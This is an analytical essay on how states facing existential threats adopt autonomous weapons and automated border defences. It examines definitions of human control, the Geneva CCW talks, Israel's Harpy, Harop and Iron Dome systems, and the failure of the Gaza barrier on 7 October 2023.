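# How states under existential threat adopt autonomous weapons and border defences

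## Autonomy in weapons, and what counts as an existential threat

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision on each one. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. US Navy ships have carried a gun that can shoot down incoming missiles by itself since 1980, and a landmine is a cruder example, triggered when someone steps on it. Great powers lead the field today, but Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, names Israel and South Korea as heavy investors too. Ukraine, Taiwan and the NATO members along Russia's border have also turned to armed drones or automated border defences. Each of these governments describes an enemy that could end its state or its independence.

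Governments use both "autonomous" and "existential" loosely, so any test of whether existential threats lead states to adopt autonomous weapons must define both terms carefully.

### The steps of an attack

An attack has five steps. A sensor detects something, perhaps a radar echo or a patch of heat. A person or a machine identifies it as a rocket rather than a bird, or a soldier rather than a farmer. The weapon tracks it as it moves. A person or a machine then decides to attack it now, and the weapon fires.

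Machines can perform all of these steps, and have long performed some without much controversy. Radar detects aircraft, and a missile's seeker tracks them. To identify a target, software compares the sensor reading with a stored pattern, such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of vehicle, and a person may or may not confirm the match. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, calls this pattern a "target profile" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The dispute over autonomous weapons is mostly about the fourth step. If the weapon makes the choice, the person who switched it on does not know who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

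This definition includes mines, even those with no computer, but excludes some more sophisticated systems. Terminal guidance, the software that steers a drone over the last stretch of flight, does not make the drone autonomous if a person has already picked the target. Targeting software is also excluded because it is not a weapon; it proposes targets to people, who then decide.

It can be hard to tell whether a person or the weapon has chosen the target, though. A loitering munition, for example, is an expendable armed drone that circles an area until a target is found, then dives into it. An officer who sends one against three launchers seen in a wood has chosen the targets, whereas an officer who sends it against any launcher in the valley has left the choice to the drone. Diplomats in Geneva discussed this distinction in 2026. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of their expert group covered systems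 that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. In September 2026 the group's chair explained how to read the newer wording, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. Users have made the choice if they have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, but not if they have named only a class of targets and let the weapon pick within it.

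The chair also stated for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon can do. The group considered but did not adopt wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. It adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and the report's definition is still a working one.

### In, on and out of the loop

Militaries usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, an operator marks a truck on a drone's camera feed, and the drone flies into it. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*,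 gives the example of a future missile that flies into airspace where radio links do not work, turns on its seeker and looks for an aircraft to hit.

One weapon can move between these modes without a change of hardware, because a setting can remove the need for a person's approval between choosing a target and firing. An operator normally has direct control of the Phalanx, the US Navy gun mentioned above. If more missiles arrive than a person can track and engage, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that reacts faster than any human could.

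This means official statements can be true and still mislead. A government can truthfully say that a person approves every shot its weapons fire, even if it could later let the same weapons fire without approval. A weapon's capabilities, the mode its crew uses and the ministry's public statements can all differ, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. Supervision can also provide less control than the word suggests, because a person "on the loop" of a system that fires within seconds may only have time to intervene after the first shot.

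Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on these weapons in 2023, would drop the "loop" vocabulary because he thinks it suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided missiles lack. The US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz argues that a commander who authorises an attack and an operator who launches the weapon have supplied that judgment. He has a point about ordinary missiles, but a 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level. Judgment exercised an hour before a strike on a patch of open sea is very different from judgment exercised a day before a strike in a city. The broader term "human control" covers both, since it includes limits that people set before launch on what a weapon may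 attack, where and for how long.

### The law of war and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, places three relevant duties on an attacker. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. The ICRC reasons that people must make these judgments, and that the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out over the whole area and period. That is manageable for missiles, radars and warships, which are military by nature. It is much harder for a truck that carried soldiers in the morning and refugees in the afternoon, or for a soldier who may be about to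 surrender. Most existing use is against military hardware in places without civilians, where these judgments are easier. The US government, which opposes a ban, has argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and so spare civilians, which could be true of some weapons while the ICRC's concern holds for others.

States have discussed new rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The CCW has banned an unused weapon before, the blinding laser. Its Group of Governmental Experts drafts possible rules and decides by consensus, so a text fails if any one party objects. Creutz points out that this lets individual great powers block decisions. The rule also lets smaller states with the same doubts stay silent and avoid losing goodwill. In November 2026 the treaty's 128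 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

Joining a consensus commits a state to little. Before the experts adopted their report in September, Turkey said it was ready to join on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and that its references to control did not require constant direct human control. Votes in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, are better evidence of a government's position.

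### What makes a threat existential

In *Existential Threat Scenarios to the State of Israel*, Winter, Michael and Shiloah (2020), researchers at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, count a threat as existential if it could do real damage to a state's existence, sovereignty or identity, or to its ability to cope with danger. Their practical test is whether the state could return to normal functioning in a reasonable time. It might be unable to do so if a foreign power conquered most of its territory or its army collapsed, but it could recover from a month of heavy rocket fire.

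The definition is broad, and no gun or drone could prevent two of the five scenarios they studied: international isolation and the breakdown of Israeli society. They also cite the political scientist Steven David, who concluded that most states that have disappeared since the Second World War fell to internal ethnic tension and a lack of international legitimacy. Outright military annihilation has been rare. A narrower definition works better for comparing how states arm themselves: a danger that a government says could end the state or its independence. This definition depends on the government's perception, whether or not an outside analyst would share it.

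Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that naming something an immediate and existential threat is itself an act that legitimises emergency measures. Scholars of the Copenhagen School, a group in security studies, call this process securitization. Winter and colleagues describe the resulting suspicion that politicians can present ordinary dangers as existential as a pretext for far-reaching steps. A government has much to gain from the label, including larger budgets, help from allies and some tolerance for leaving treaties. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that several European states had recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines over Russian threats, which can be real and still help governments justify such a step.

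The language of existential threat can reflect real public fear as well as tactics. The article *Deep securitization and Israel's "Demographic Demon"* argues that securitization theory pays too little attention to societies that profoundly doubt their own survival, where public debate already treats the danger as probable and lasting. A leader in such a society who speaks of annihilation may just be saying what most voters think. Barak and Sheffer (2009), in *Existential threats and civil-security relations*, found politicians and citizens across the world, including in the United States, who "believe and declare" that their states face existential threats.

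If nearly every state claims to face an existential threat, that claim cannot explain why some automate more than others. Better evidence comes from changes over time, such as whether a government loosened human control after the danger grew or had already done so in quiet years.

### Five kinds of danger

Ukraine is the clearest case of a state under existential threat. Russia's full-scale invasion, launched in February 2022, is still under way, and Vladimir Putin has denied that Ukrainians are a separate people.

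Taiwan fears an invasion by China, which claims the island and has not renounced force, but China's army would first have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland fear a Russian invasion. Unlike Taiwan, they have allies committed by treaty to collective defence. Their history also sets them apart from most of those allies, because the Soviet Union annexed the three Baltic states in 1940 and took territory from Finland.

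South Korea borders nuclear-armed North Korea, and the Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice, not a peace treaty. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. Israel faces rocket fire and raids by armed groups, several of them backed by Iran. These groups can kill many people, but they could hardly conquer the country alone. The case for calling the threat existential rests on enemies attacking together, as in Winter and colleagues' scenario of Iran and its partners overwhelming Israel's defences with precision missiles. Israel also differs from the other states in its military edge over its neighbours and in what the same researchers call its image of "unconventional deterrence", which refers to the nuclear weapons it is widely believed to have.

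These dangers call for different machines. A rocket leaves the defender only seconds to respond, which favours automatic interception. Guarding a long, quiet border takes thousands of dull hours, which favours machines that can keep watch. On a front where both sides jam radio signals, a drone often misses if it needs its pilot until the last moment. The ships of an invasion fleet are large and military by nature. They also sail in what Horowitz would call a "clean" environment, where autonomy is easiest to trust.

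### Four explanations

A government that expects to lose everything would probably care less about accidents, criticism or legal doubt. If threats to survival drive adoption, we would expect states to adopt new autonomous systems after shocks such as an invasion or a massacre, and to choose weapons suited to the particular attack they fear. We would also expect them to resist binding limits on those weapons, keep scarce ones at home instead of selling them, and relax rules on human control in emergencies. Even US policy allows for such exceptions, since the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive its senior-level review in cases of "urgent military need".

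Fear for its survival can also give a state reason to control autonomous weapons more tightly. On a tense border with a nuclear-armed neighbour, a gun that fires by mistake might start the war it is meant to deter. Once war has begun, that risk largely disappears. The explanation therefore predicts more caution in South Korea than in Ukraine, even if both governments are equally afraid.

States may adopt autonomous weapons because they are short of soldiers. Creutz lists freed manpower among the advantages that developers claim for these weapons. If that is the motive, states would first automate jobs that take many people, such as guard duty, and adoption would follow birth rates and recruitment figures more closely than the enemy's actions. Armies would also move from keeping a human "in" the loop to keeping one "on" the loop, because a remotely fired gun that needs its own operator around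 the clock protects that operator but saves few posts, whereas having one person supervise ten guns saves many. Countries with shrinking populations and no dangerous neighbour would also be buying similar equipment.

A state may develop autonomous weapons mainly because its arms industry wants buyers, not because its border needs defending. In that case, one would expect companies to design weapons for foreign customers and sell them to governments that face nothing like the danger their own country does. Brochures might advertise automatic modes that the home army leaves switched off. The government would defend its freedom to export the weapons at least as hard as its freedom to use them. War makes this motive harder to separate from a response to a real threat, because weapons that have been used in combat sell better, and an industry that grew because of a real threat can later have its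 own reasons to keep going.

**Dependence on an ally.** Winter and colleagues treat the relationship with the United States as a pillar of Israel's security, and the other governments here also rely heavily on American arms or guarantees. If dependence shapes policy, a state should buy what its ally funds, vote as its ally votes and use its ally's phrases. Washington speaks of "appropriate" human judgment and has consistently opposed the campaigners' term "meaningful human control", so a government's choice between the two is some evidence of whose influence it is under. A state that doubts its ally, however, should favour weapons it can build alone. Because dependence can explain both loyalty and hedging, it risks explaining any policy, so testing it requires dates that show whether policy changed when Washington changed its position or when the enemy acted.

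The four explanations overlap. For example, a small country facing a large enemy is short of soldiers partly because of that enemy. A threat to survival is not necessary for building autonomous weapons, since the great powers that lead the field face no neighbour able to conquer them. But it may still affect how fast a state adopts such weapons, which kinds it picks and how much control it gives up.

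Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, helps explain why a state that wants a weapon may still be unable to adopt it. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute summarises it, a state needs the money to buy or build an innovation and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to use it. Applied here, the theory suggests that cheap drones with guidance software should spread quickly, at least among armies willing to reorganise around them, while layered missile defence should stay with the few states that can afford it.

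The organisational half of the theory is difficult to measure. Horowitz tested the theory on armed groups that took up suicide bombing, using a group's age as the sign of its rigidity. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly review forum, critics argued that size was a better sign. With states, calling an army flexible because it adopted the weapon doesn't explain why it did so. It is safer to look for organisational changes, such as a new drone branch or a rewritten training course. A state without them may adopt slowly even if it feels as threatened as one that adopts quickly.

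## Israel's Harpy and Iron Dome: attacking radars and intercepting rockets

Harpy and Iron Dome are Israeli weapons: Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars, and Iron Dome is a missile battery that shoots down rockets. Neither leaves much room for a person to decide on each target. A crew launches Harpy towards an area, and it strikes whichever matching radar it finds there, perhaps hours later. Iron Dome's software predicts where a rocket will land and plans how to stop it, and an officer has seconds to approve the plan. This lack of time explains much of the limited human role in Iron Dome, but it explains much less in Harpy's case because Harpy can circle for nine hours.

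### How Harpy finds a radar

An air force that wants to fly over enemy territory must first deal with the missile batteries on the ground. These rely on radar to find aircraft, and a radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. But its crew can move it overnight, or keep it switched off until aircraft come close. Harpy is a weapon for targets "that you know are there, but not exactly where" (quoted in Bode and Watts, 2023, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*).

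Before launch, the crew enters a route or coordinates for the area to search and the frequency bands of the radars it wants to destroy. Harpy launches from a canister on land or on a ship, flies to the area and circles. Its seeker, in effect a radio receiver, compares incoming signals with the stored bands. When one matches, Harpy homes in on the source and dives without human approval. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy can break off and go back to circling.

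The crew has therefore chosen a class of target and a place, while the weapon picks the individual radar. That makes Harpy an autonomous weapon on the reading the chair gave in Geneva in September 2026. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025). This language is unusual for the industry. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that makers advertise most of them as keeping a human in the loop.

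In the early 2000s IAI developed a datalink that lets a person designate Harpy's target remotely. Bode and Watts could not establish whether or when crews run the weapon in its autonomous mode.

### Why a radar is easier to recognise than a person

A radar transmits at high power in a pattern that engineers can record in advance, so the Harpy's seeker only has to match a few measurements. Recognising a human fighter is harder, because software would have to distinguish a rifle from a tool such as a rake in a camera image. A missile battery's targeting radar also has no everyday civilian use, unlike a truck.

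The enemy's one easy defence is to switch the radar off, but that gives the attacker much of what it wants. IAI advertises Harpy as "creating a safe corridor inside enemy airspace", and a radar that is off does little to threaten aircraft in that corridor.

Harpy's radio seeker can match a radar's signal, but it cannot detect civilians near the transmitter. If the enemy places a radar beside a block of flats, the radar remains a military objective, but the expected harm to civilians may make the attack unlawful. Airports, ships and weather services also use radars, and a crew that enters too broad a frequency band could cause the weapon to attack one of these.

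The situation can also change after launch. Suppose a crew launches Harpy at six in the morning, after checking that no civilians are near the suspected battery. If the radar stays off until two in the afternoon, the strike rests on a judgment made eight hours earlier, and a column of refugees may have stopped beside the battery since then. Friendly troops may also have captured the battery at noon and switched it on to learn how it works.

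A larger search area gives the commander more ground to judge before launch. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, and doubling the radius quadruples the area. Bode and Watts draw on the campaign group Article 36, which argues that a larger area and a longer flight make a weapon less predictable and so reduce human control. They recommend limiting both and keeping loitering munitions that work autonomously out of populated areas. A crew could use Harpy within such rules by drawing a small search area over empty country and limiting the flight to an hour, but it would lose much of the benefit of a weapon designed to wait for its target.

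### Harop and its operator

IAI began work on a successor, Harop, in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. Harop carries a daylight and infrared camera and sends video to an operator. It flies to a holding area by itself and circles there, also for up to nine hours. The operator then directs it towards a possible target and studies the video before ordering the attack, so someone would have had a chance to see the refugees. Harop tracks the target and dives, but the operator can still call it off and use the same munition to attack again.

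IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) presents the "man-in-the-loop" as a way to avoid collateral damage. A more practical reason to have an operator is that Harop's camera lets it attack targets that do not transmit, such as command posts, supply depots and tanks, which are harder for software to classify than a radar. The operator's control depends on the radio link. IAI advertises immunity to jamming of satellite navigation, but that would not protect the video link.

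The apparent move towards human control from Harpy to Harop may not have continued. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a newer, smaller munition with both a radar-hunting seeker and a camera, capable of "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types". If crews use the automatic function with the camera, the software would have to use appearance to identify objects that emit no radar signal, so the argument that radars are easy to recognise would no longer apply.

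### From a rocket's launch to its interception

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers with 20 missiles each, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*. The system made its first interception on 7 April 2011. In a simple case, a group in Gaza fires one unguided rocket at Sderot, an Israeli town next to the strip.

The radar detects the rocket within seconds and measures its position repeatedly. Once the motor has burned out, gravity and air resistance largely determine the rest of the path, so the software can predict the impact point. If that point is in an empty field, the battery lets the rocket fall. If it is in a protected area, the software marks the rocket as a threat and starts to plan an interception.

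According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, the software evaluates more than 800 possible interceptions for each target within a few seconds, considering which launcher is best placed, where debris might land and whether friendly aircraft are nearby. It then proposes one solution for the operator to approve before firing. The operator can instead pick another plan or override the system and assign a particular launcher. After approval, the interceptor flies to the planned meeting point, finds the rocket with its own sensor and explodes close to it.

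By this account Iron Dome has a human in the loop, because detection, prediction, planning and guidance are automatic but the launch is not. People also decide, long before any rocket appears, which areas to protect, where interceptors may not fly and how sensitive the radar should be. The operator has only a few seconds to act and must work within those decisions.

### How many seconds are left

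Residents of Sderot have 15 seconds to reach shelter, according to The Jerusalem Post. *You Have 15 Seconds to Take Cover, Run!*, an article by an Israeli diplomat from the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same figure for towns along the Gaza border. This is the time from siren to impact, which is shorter than the rocket's flight. Israel National News reports that for launches from Lebanon, the army detects a rocket 15 to 90 seconds before sounding the siren. It waits partly to be surer of the trajectory and partly to keep each town's warning time constant. A battery's crew may therefore have more time to respond than residents have to reach shelter.

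In a bad case, the crew's clock starts with the siren, 15 seconds before impact. The software might take two seconds to settle on a plan, and the interceptor six to reach the rocket. The two might also have to meet at least four seconds before impact, so that the explosion happens well above the houses. These three figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they would leave the operator 15 − 2 − 6 − 4 = 3 seconds. If the radar picked up the rocket five seconds before the siren, the operator would have eight.

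| Place | Warning time | Left for a person, counting from the siren | Left if detection comes 5 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sderot | 15 s | 3 s | 8 s |
| Ashkelon | 30 s | 18 s | 23 s |
| Ashdod | 45 s | 33 s | 38 s |
| Tel Aviv | 90 s | 78 s | 83 s |

The figures for the more distant cities are probably too high, since an interceptor may need to fly further. Those for Sderot are close to what officers describe. In Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers*, a set of interviews from April 2017, Lieutenant Dima Kisilov said he had at most 15 seconds to decide on a rocket, and usually less. When four rockets flew towards Eilat that February, the whole episode took 14 seconds.

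In three seconds, an operator can check one thing on a screen and press a button, but can't ask a superior. If four rockets arrive together, the operator has less than a second for each and can realistically only accept or reject the plan as a whole. Slower targets leave more time. In 2014, another officer from the same interviews saw an unidentified drone approaching from Gaza and was able to radio the commander of the air force, who cleared him to fire a Patriot, an older American-made missile.

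### What the officer's approval adds

Kisilov denied that Iron Dome has any "auto-pilot". He said the radar also picks up birds and clouds, and even when it detects a rocket, the crew must judge whether it threatens Israel or belongs to the fighting inside Egypt's Sinai. At Eilat, before firing, he consulted a technician who was looking at slightly different data. Officers talking to a newspaper have reason to stress their own part, but the detail about the technician is persuasive because a second source of information lets a person contribute something the software has not already taken into account.

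In March 2018, an Iron Dome battery near Gaza launched ten interceptors at machine-gun fire after its radar registered the bullets as rockets. "We had five seconds to decide," Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, told Zitun in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*. He attributed the launch to very sensitive settings and a policy of not taking chances, and said there had been no human or technical error. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) gives a price of $50,000 per missile, so the ten interceptors cost about half a million dollars.

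Human approval did not prevent the false launch because the crew had little to go on except the radar picture that had caused the software's error. They also knew that a wasted interceptor costs money, while a missed rocket could kill a family. Under those conditions, a sensible officer will approve almost anything that might be a rocket. The earlier decision to set the sensitivity so high mattered more than the crew's approval.

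Critics of autonomous weapons disagree about whether this is enough control. Human Rights Watch complained in 2012 that people's involvement in such systems, where it exists at all, is limited to accepting or overriding a computer's plan within seconds. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought in 2020 that Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control, because it works within tight limits, targets munitions and can be overridden. Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which quotes both groups, sides with Human Rights Watch. It argues that an operator needs to understand both the situation and how the software ranks threats, and that air-defence crews often lack one or the other.

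Both groups have a point, because they are looking at different kinds of control. The officer has little control over each interception, but people have fairly strong control in advance over what the battery may shoot at and where.

### What the interception rates measure

The Israeli army usually gives Iron Dome's success rate as about 90 per cent. It claimed that rate in May 2021, for example, after militants had launched 4,070 rockets, according to Lappin's *Iron Dome sustains interception rate*. The rate counts only the rockets that Iron Dome tries to intercept, and the system ignores those heading for open ground. For this reason, it stopped only about a quarter of the more than 2,000 rockets that armed groups fired in 2012, according to *The Almost Impenetrable Dome* by Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to the United States. A battery that stops 500 rockets out of 2,000 has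 a success rate of 25 per cent if every launch is counted, but 90 per cent if it tried to hit only about 555 of them.

The higher figure is the fairer measure of the interceptor, but it excludes the ten missiles fired at bullets and may exclude rockets that the software wrongly expected to land in a field. It also gives no evidence of whether the officer's approval made any difference.

Ynetnews put deaths at one for every 110 rockets in the 2008 fighting, before Iron Dome, and one for every 750 in 2014. Sirens and shelters also save lives, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to Iron Dome.

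Iran's ballistic missiles fly higher and faster than Gaza's rockets, and Israel defends against them mainly with two other systems, Arrow and David's Sling, as ABC News' *'David's Sling' and 'Arrow' anti-missile systems* (2026) explains. People often mistakenly quote those systems' results as Iron Dome's success rate.

In April 2024 Israel said it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of more than 300 drones and missiles. Some of the missiles had failed on their own, and those failures should not be counted as interceptions. In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, of which around 10 per cent failed, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*.

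INSS's *The Israel–Iran War* put Israel's early success rate against ballistic missiles in the 12-day war of June 2025 at about 95 per cent. The Israel Ministry of Defense's official assessment, *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025), gave a lower rate of 86 per cent for ballistic missiles, and over 99 per cent for drones. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* counted 59 to 64 impacts from about 550 missiles, so 88 to 90 per cent did not hit Israeli soil. That share includes missiles that broke up or fell short, so it is a different measure from the success rates.

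The figures for 2026 are harder to reconcile. *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (The New Arab, 2026) quotes an analyst who says army statements up to 27 March implied an interception rate of about 92 per cent. *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (Israel Hayom, 2026) gives the army's later totals of about 550 missiles and 90 impacts, so roughly 16 per cent got through in some form, or 14 per cent using The New Arab's total of 650 launches. The gap may partly reflect a real decline, since the defences seem to have let more missiles through as the war went on. It is also partly due to cluster warheads, which caused 64 of the 90 impacts. These release many small bombs, often too high up for an interceptor to stop them, and it is unclear how to score a missile that the defenders hit after it has released its bombs.

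The rate also depends on how commanders use their missiles. By late March, Israel was reportedly saving its Arrow interceptors and relying more on David's Sling. After Iranian missiles got through at Dimona and Arad, officials said the choice of David's Sling was related to available reserves, according to Ynetnews' *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad*. In a long war, people's most important decisions may be which targets to prioritize for scarce interceptors, and they can make them hours or days before a launch.

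### The case for automatic defence against objects

A rocket flying towards a town has nobody on board, cannot surrender and has no innocent purpose, so most of the judgments that the law of war requires of an attacker are easy. A mistaken launch usually wastes only an interceptor, but an operator who takes ten seconds to think may do more harm to civilians than a machine that takes one. Defense One (2025) extends the argument to drones, which enemies can now send in ever larger swarms, and cites the US Navy's Phalanx gun as a precedent.

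The argument is sound for a ship on the open sea, but over land, falling debris can endanger people. Israeli security officials criticised the wider use of David's Sling in 2026 because low-altitude interceptions can scatter debris and bomblets over several places. Air defences can also hit crewed aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy jet as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The safety of a rule that allows automatic fire at "objects" therefore depends on how well the system recognises the ones with people inside.

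Harpy fits the argument less well than Iron Dome does. Both attack objects, but a radar usually has a crew close by, and Harpy's warhead will probably kill them. This can be lawful because the crew are combatants, but Harpy still kills people without a person choosing the particular target, whereas Iron Dome is meant to destroy incoming rockets that threaten lives.

Bode and Watts worry more broadly that diplomats concentrate on future weapons and treat existing air defences as settled, which could make a few seconds of approval the accepted standard for human control. That would be a serious problem if governments applied the standard to weapons that attack people, but this risk is not a good reason to slow down Iron Dome.

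### What each design owes to the threat

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which lost roughly a hundred aircraft in under three weeks, most of them to Soviet-supplied missiles and guns. Such losses are especially dangerous for Israel. Within its pre-1967 borders the country is only about 15 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and its army depends on reservists who need time to mobilise, so the air force has to hold the enemy back until they arrive. A weapon that destroys air-defence radars without risking a pilot helps protect the air force from these losses.

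The timing of Harpy's development does not fit an emergency response well. Bode and Watts date it to the 1980s and 1990s. In June 1982, Israel destroyed most of Syria's missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa valley in a single day, using crewed jets and simpler drones, so the air force had shown that it could beat these defences by other means before Harpy matured. The United States developed a loitering anti-radar missile, Tacit Rainbow, in the same period and cancelled it in 1991. Greater fear of enemy air defences, foreign customers, or both may explain why Israel continued with Harpy. Taiwan later built a comparable drone.

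The threat to Israel explains why Harpy attacks radars better than it explains why Harpy has no operator. A munition that circles for nine hours usually leaves time for a person to approve the strike, although a radar that transmits only briefly may not. The technology of the day is a more likely reason for the lack of an operator. A dependable long-distance link was hard to build and easy to jam, and a radar was one of the few targets that a simple seeker could recognise unaided. When links and cameras improved, IAI built Harop with an operator, even though Israel's enemies were much the same.

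Iron Dome came sooner after the shock that prompted it than Harpy did. Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into northern Israel in 2006, and Israel designed and deployed the new system in four years. The United States later paid for many of its batteries and interceptors, so the pace of its expansion also reflects an ally's support. But by Winter and colleagues' test, rockets from Gaza were not an existential threat. Any state with hostile rocket crews five kilometres from a town would need similar automation, even if its survival were not at risk.

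Iran's missiles come much closer to an existential threat, particularly in large numbers, but they leave people more time to react. Civilians get about ten minutes' notice once the army detects a launch from Iran, compared with 15 seconds in Sderot, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF Home Front Command set to alter warning times for Iranian attacks*. Large salvos can use up much of that time, and an officer who fired an Arrow at a missile from Syria in 2017 said he had nobody to consult. Even so, how much Israel automates its defences depends more on the launcher's distance than on the damage the missile could do to the state.

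## Israel's Gaza barrier and targeting software, before and after 7 October 2023

Iron Dome can stop rockets from Gaza, but not people who walk, drive or fly across the border. To keep them out, Israel relied on a fence with sensors, cameras and remotely fired machine guns, which a small number of soldiers could guard. Hamas broke through the fence in one morning, on 7 October 2023. In the war that followed, the Israeli army used software to suggest people and buildings to bomb, and the army also let officers risk far more civilian lives in each strike than before. These two changes came within weeks of each other, and many accounts treat them as one.

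### A border guarded from a control room

For a long time, soldiers in vehicles patrolled most of Gaza's 51-kilometre border with Israel. StrategyPage's *Iron Man Is Jewish* (2008) explains that the army wanted to replace these patrols because Palestinian fighters often attacked them, killed some soldiers each year and had captured one in 2006. The army turned to Sentry Tech, a gun station made by state-owned Rafael and known to Israeli soldiers as "Sees-Fires".

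Each station is a small unmanned tower with a machine gun behind folding shields. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza*, a fibre-optic cable connects the gun to its operator, and the army kept infantry in reserve. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes the operators as observers who watch the border from a command centre. One such command centre was at Nahal Oz, a small base next to the border. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes soldiers there watching live footage around the clock in a windowless room and controlling a camera and a machine gun a couple of miles away.

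Firing the gun takes several steps, most of them carried out by people. A sensor or camera picks up movement near the fence, and an observer, usually a young female conscript, studies the picture to decide whether it shows a farmer or a gunman. In Israeli press accounts from around 2010, the observer then asks a more senior officer for permission, aims through the camera and shoots. The army keeps its rules of engagement secret, so the public does not know which officer had to approve or under what conditions.

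As the army has used them, the guns keep a human in the loop. Defense Industry Daily reported that, "for now," a person had to activate and fire them. The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* said that humans "usually" control the gun turrets and the Jaguar, an armed robot that patrols the same border. This wording suggests that observers of the industry saw the operator as a choice the army could reverse, though it isn't evidence that a gun at Gaza ever fired by itself. South Korea's sentry guns raise the same doubt about whether human control will last.

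In December 2021 Israel finished a much stronger barrier that cost about 3.5 billion shekels ($1.1 billion). A fence about six metres high ran along the border, above an underground concrete wall with sensors to detect tunnelling. Ministers presented it as protection for nearby towns. The system still depended on soldiers reaching any gap quickly, because the fence and cameras could only delay and watch people trying to cross.

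### How the barrier failed

At about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas began firing thousands of rockets, which sent many Israeli soldiers into shelters. Small drones dropped explosives on the towers that held cameras, guns and communications equipment, and Hamas later published video of the drone attacks. Its fighters then blew holes in the fence or flew over it. DW reported that they knocked out surveillance cameras, overpowered hundreds of soldiers and met little resistance for hours.

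Once the cameras and communication links were gone, an observer could not aim a remote gun or tell her commander where the fence was open. A patrol, by contrast, can still see and shoot if it loses its radio.

Moving soldiers from patrols into control rooms had also concentrated much of the border's defence in a few buildings, some of them very close to the fence. At Nahal Oz, the people who were supposed to direct help to the border needed rescuing themselves. Attackers took seven observers to Gaza at about half past ten. They later set fire to a building where 22 soldiers were under siege, and 15 of them died, according to Israel National News.

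The army's Southern Command had planned for a worst case of about 70 attackers crossing at two places, according to an army inquiry that Ynet reported. About 5,000 came. A few guns and a fast reserve force might have coped with 70 attackers, but they would probably have failed against 5,000 even if every camera had kept working.

Reserves were also few and slow to arrive. About 120 attackers occupied the army base at the Erez crossing, and a rescue force arrived only at around three in the afternoon, according to Ynet's *No defense plan, and 120 terrorists took over the base*. In Kibbutz Be'eri, residents fought almost alone for the first seven hours. The attackers killed 101 civilians and 31 security personnel there, according to army findings reported in The Times of Israel's *Failure and slaughter*.

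The inquiries blamed beliefs more than equipment. All Israel News' *Oct 7 failure investigations* lists ignored warning signs, too few troops at the border and command problems. In November 2025 a panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. Lappin reported that the panel named six main causes, including a failure to engage with "Jericho Wall", Israel's name for a Hamas plan for a mass ground invasion. According to the inquiry that Ynet covered, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the army three months before the attack to focus on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. An army that investigates itself has a motive to share the blame with politicians, but most of these findings embarrass the army too.

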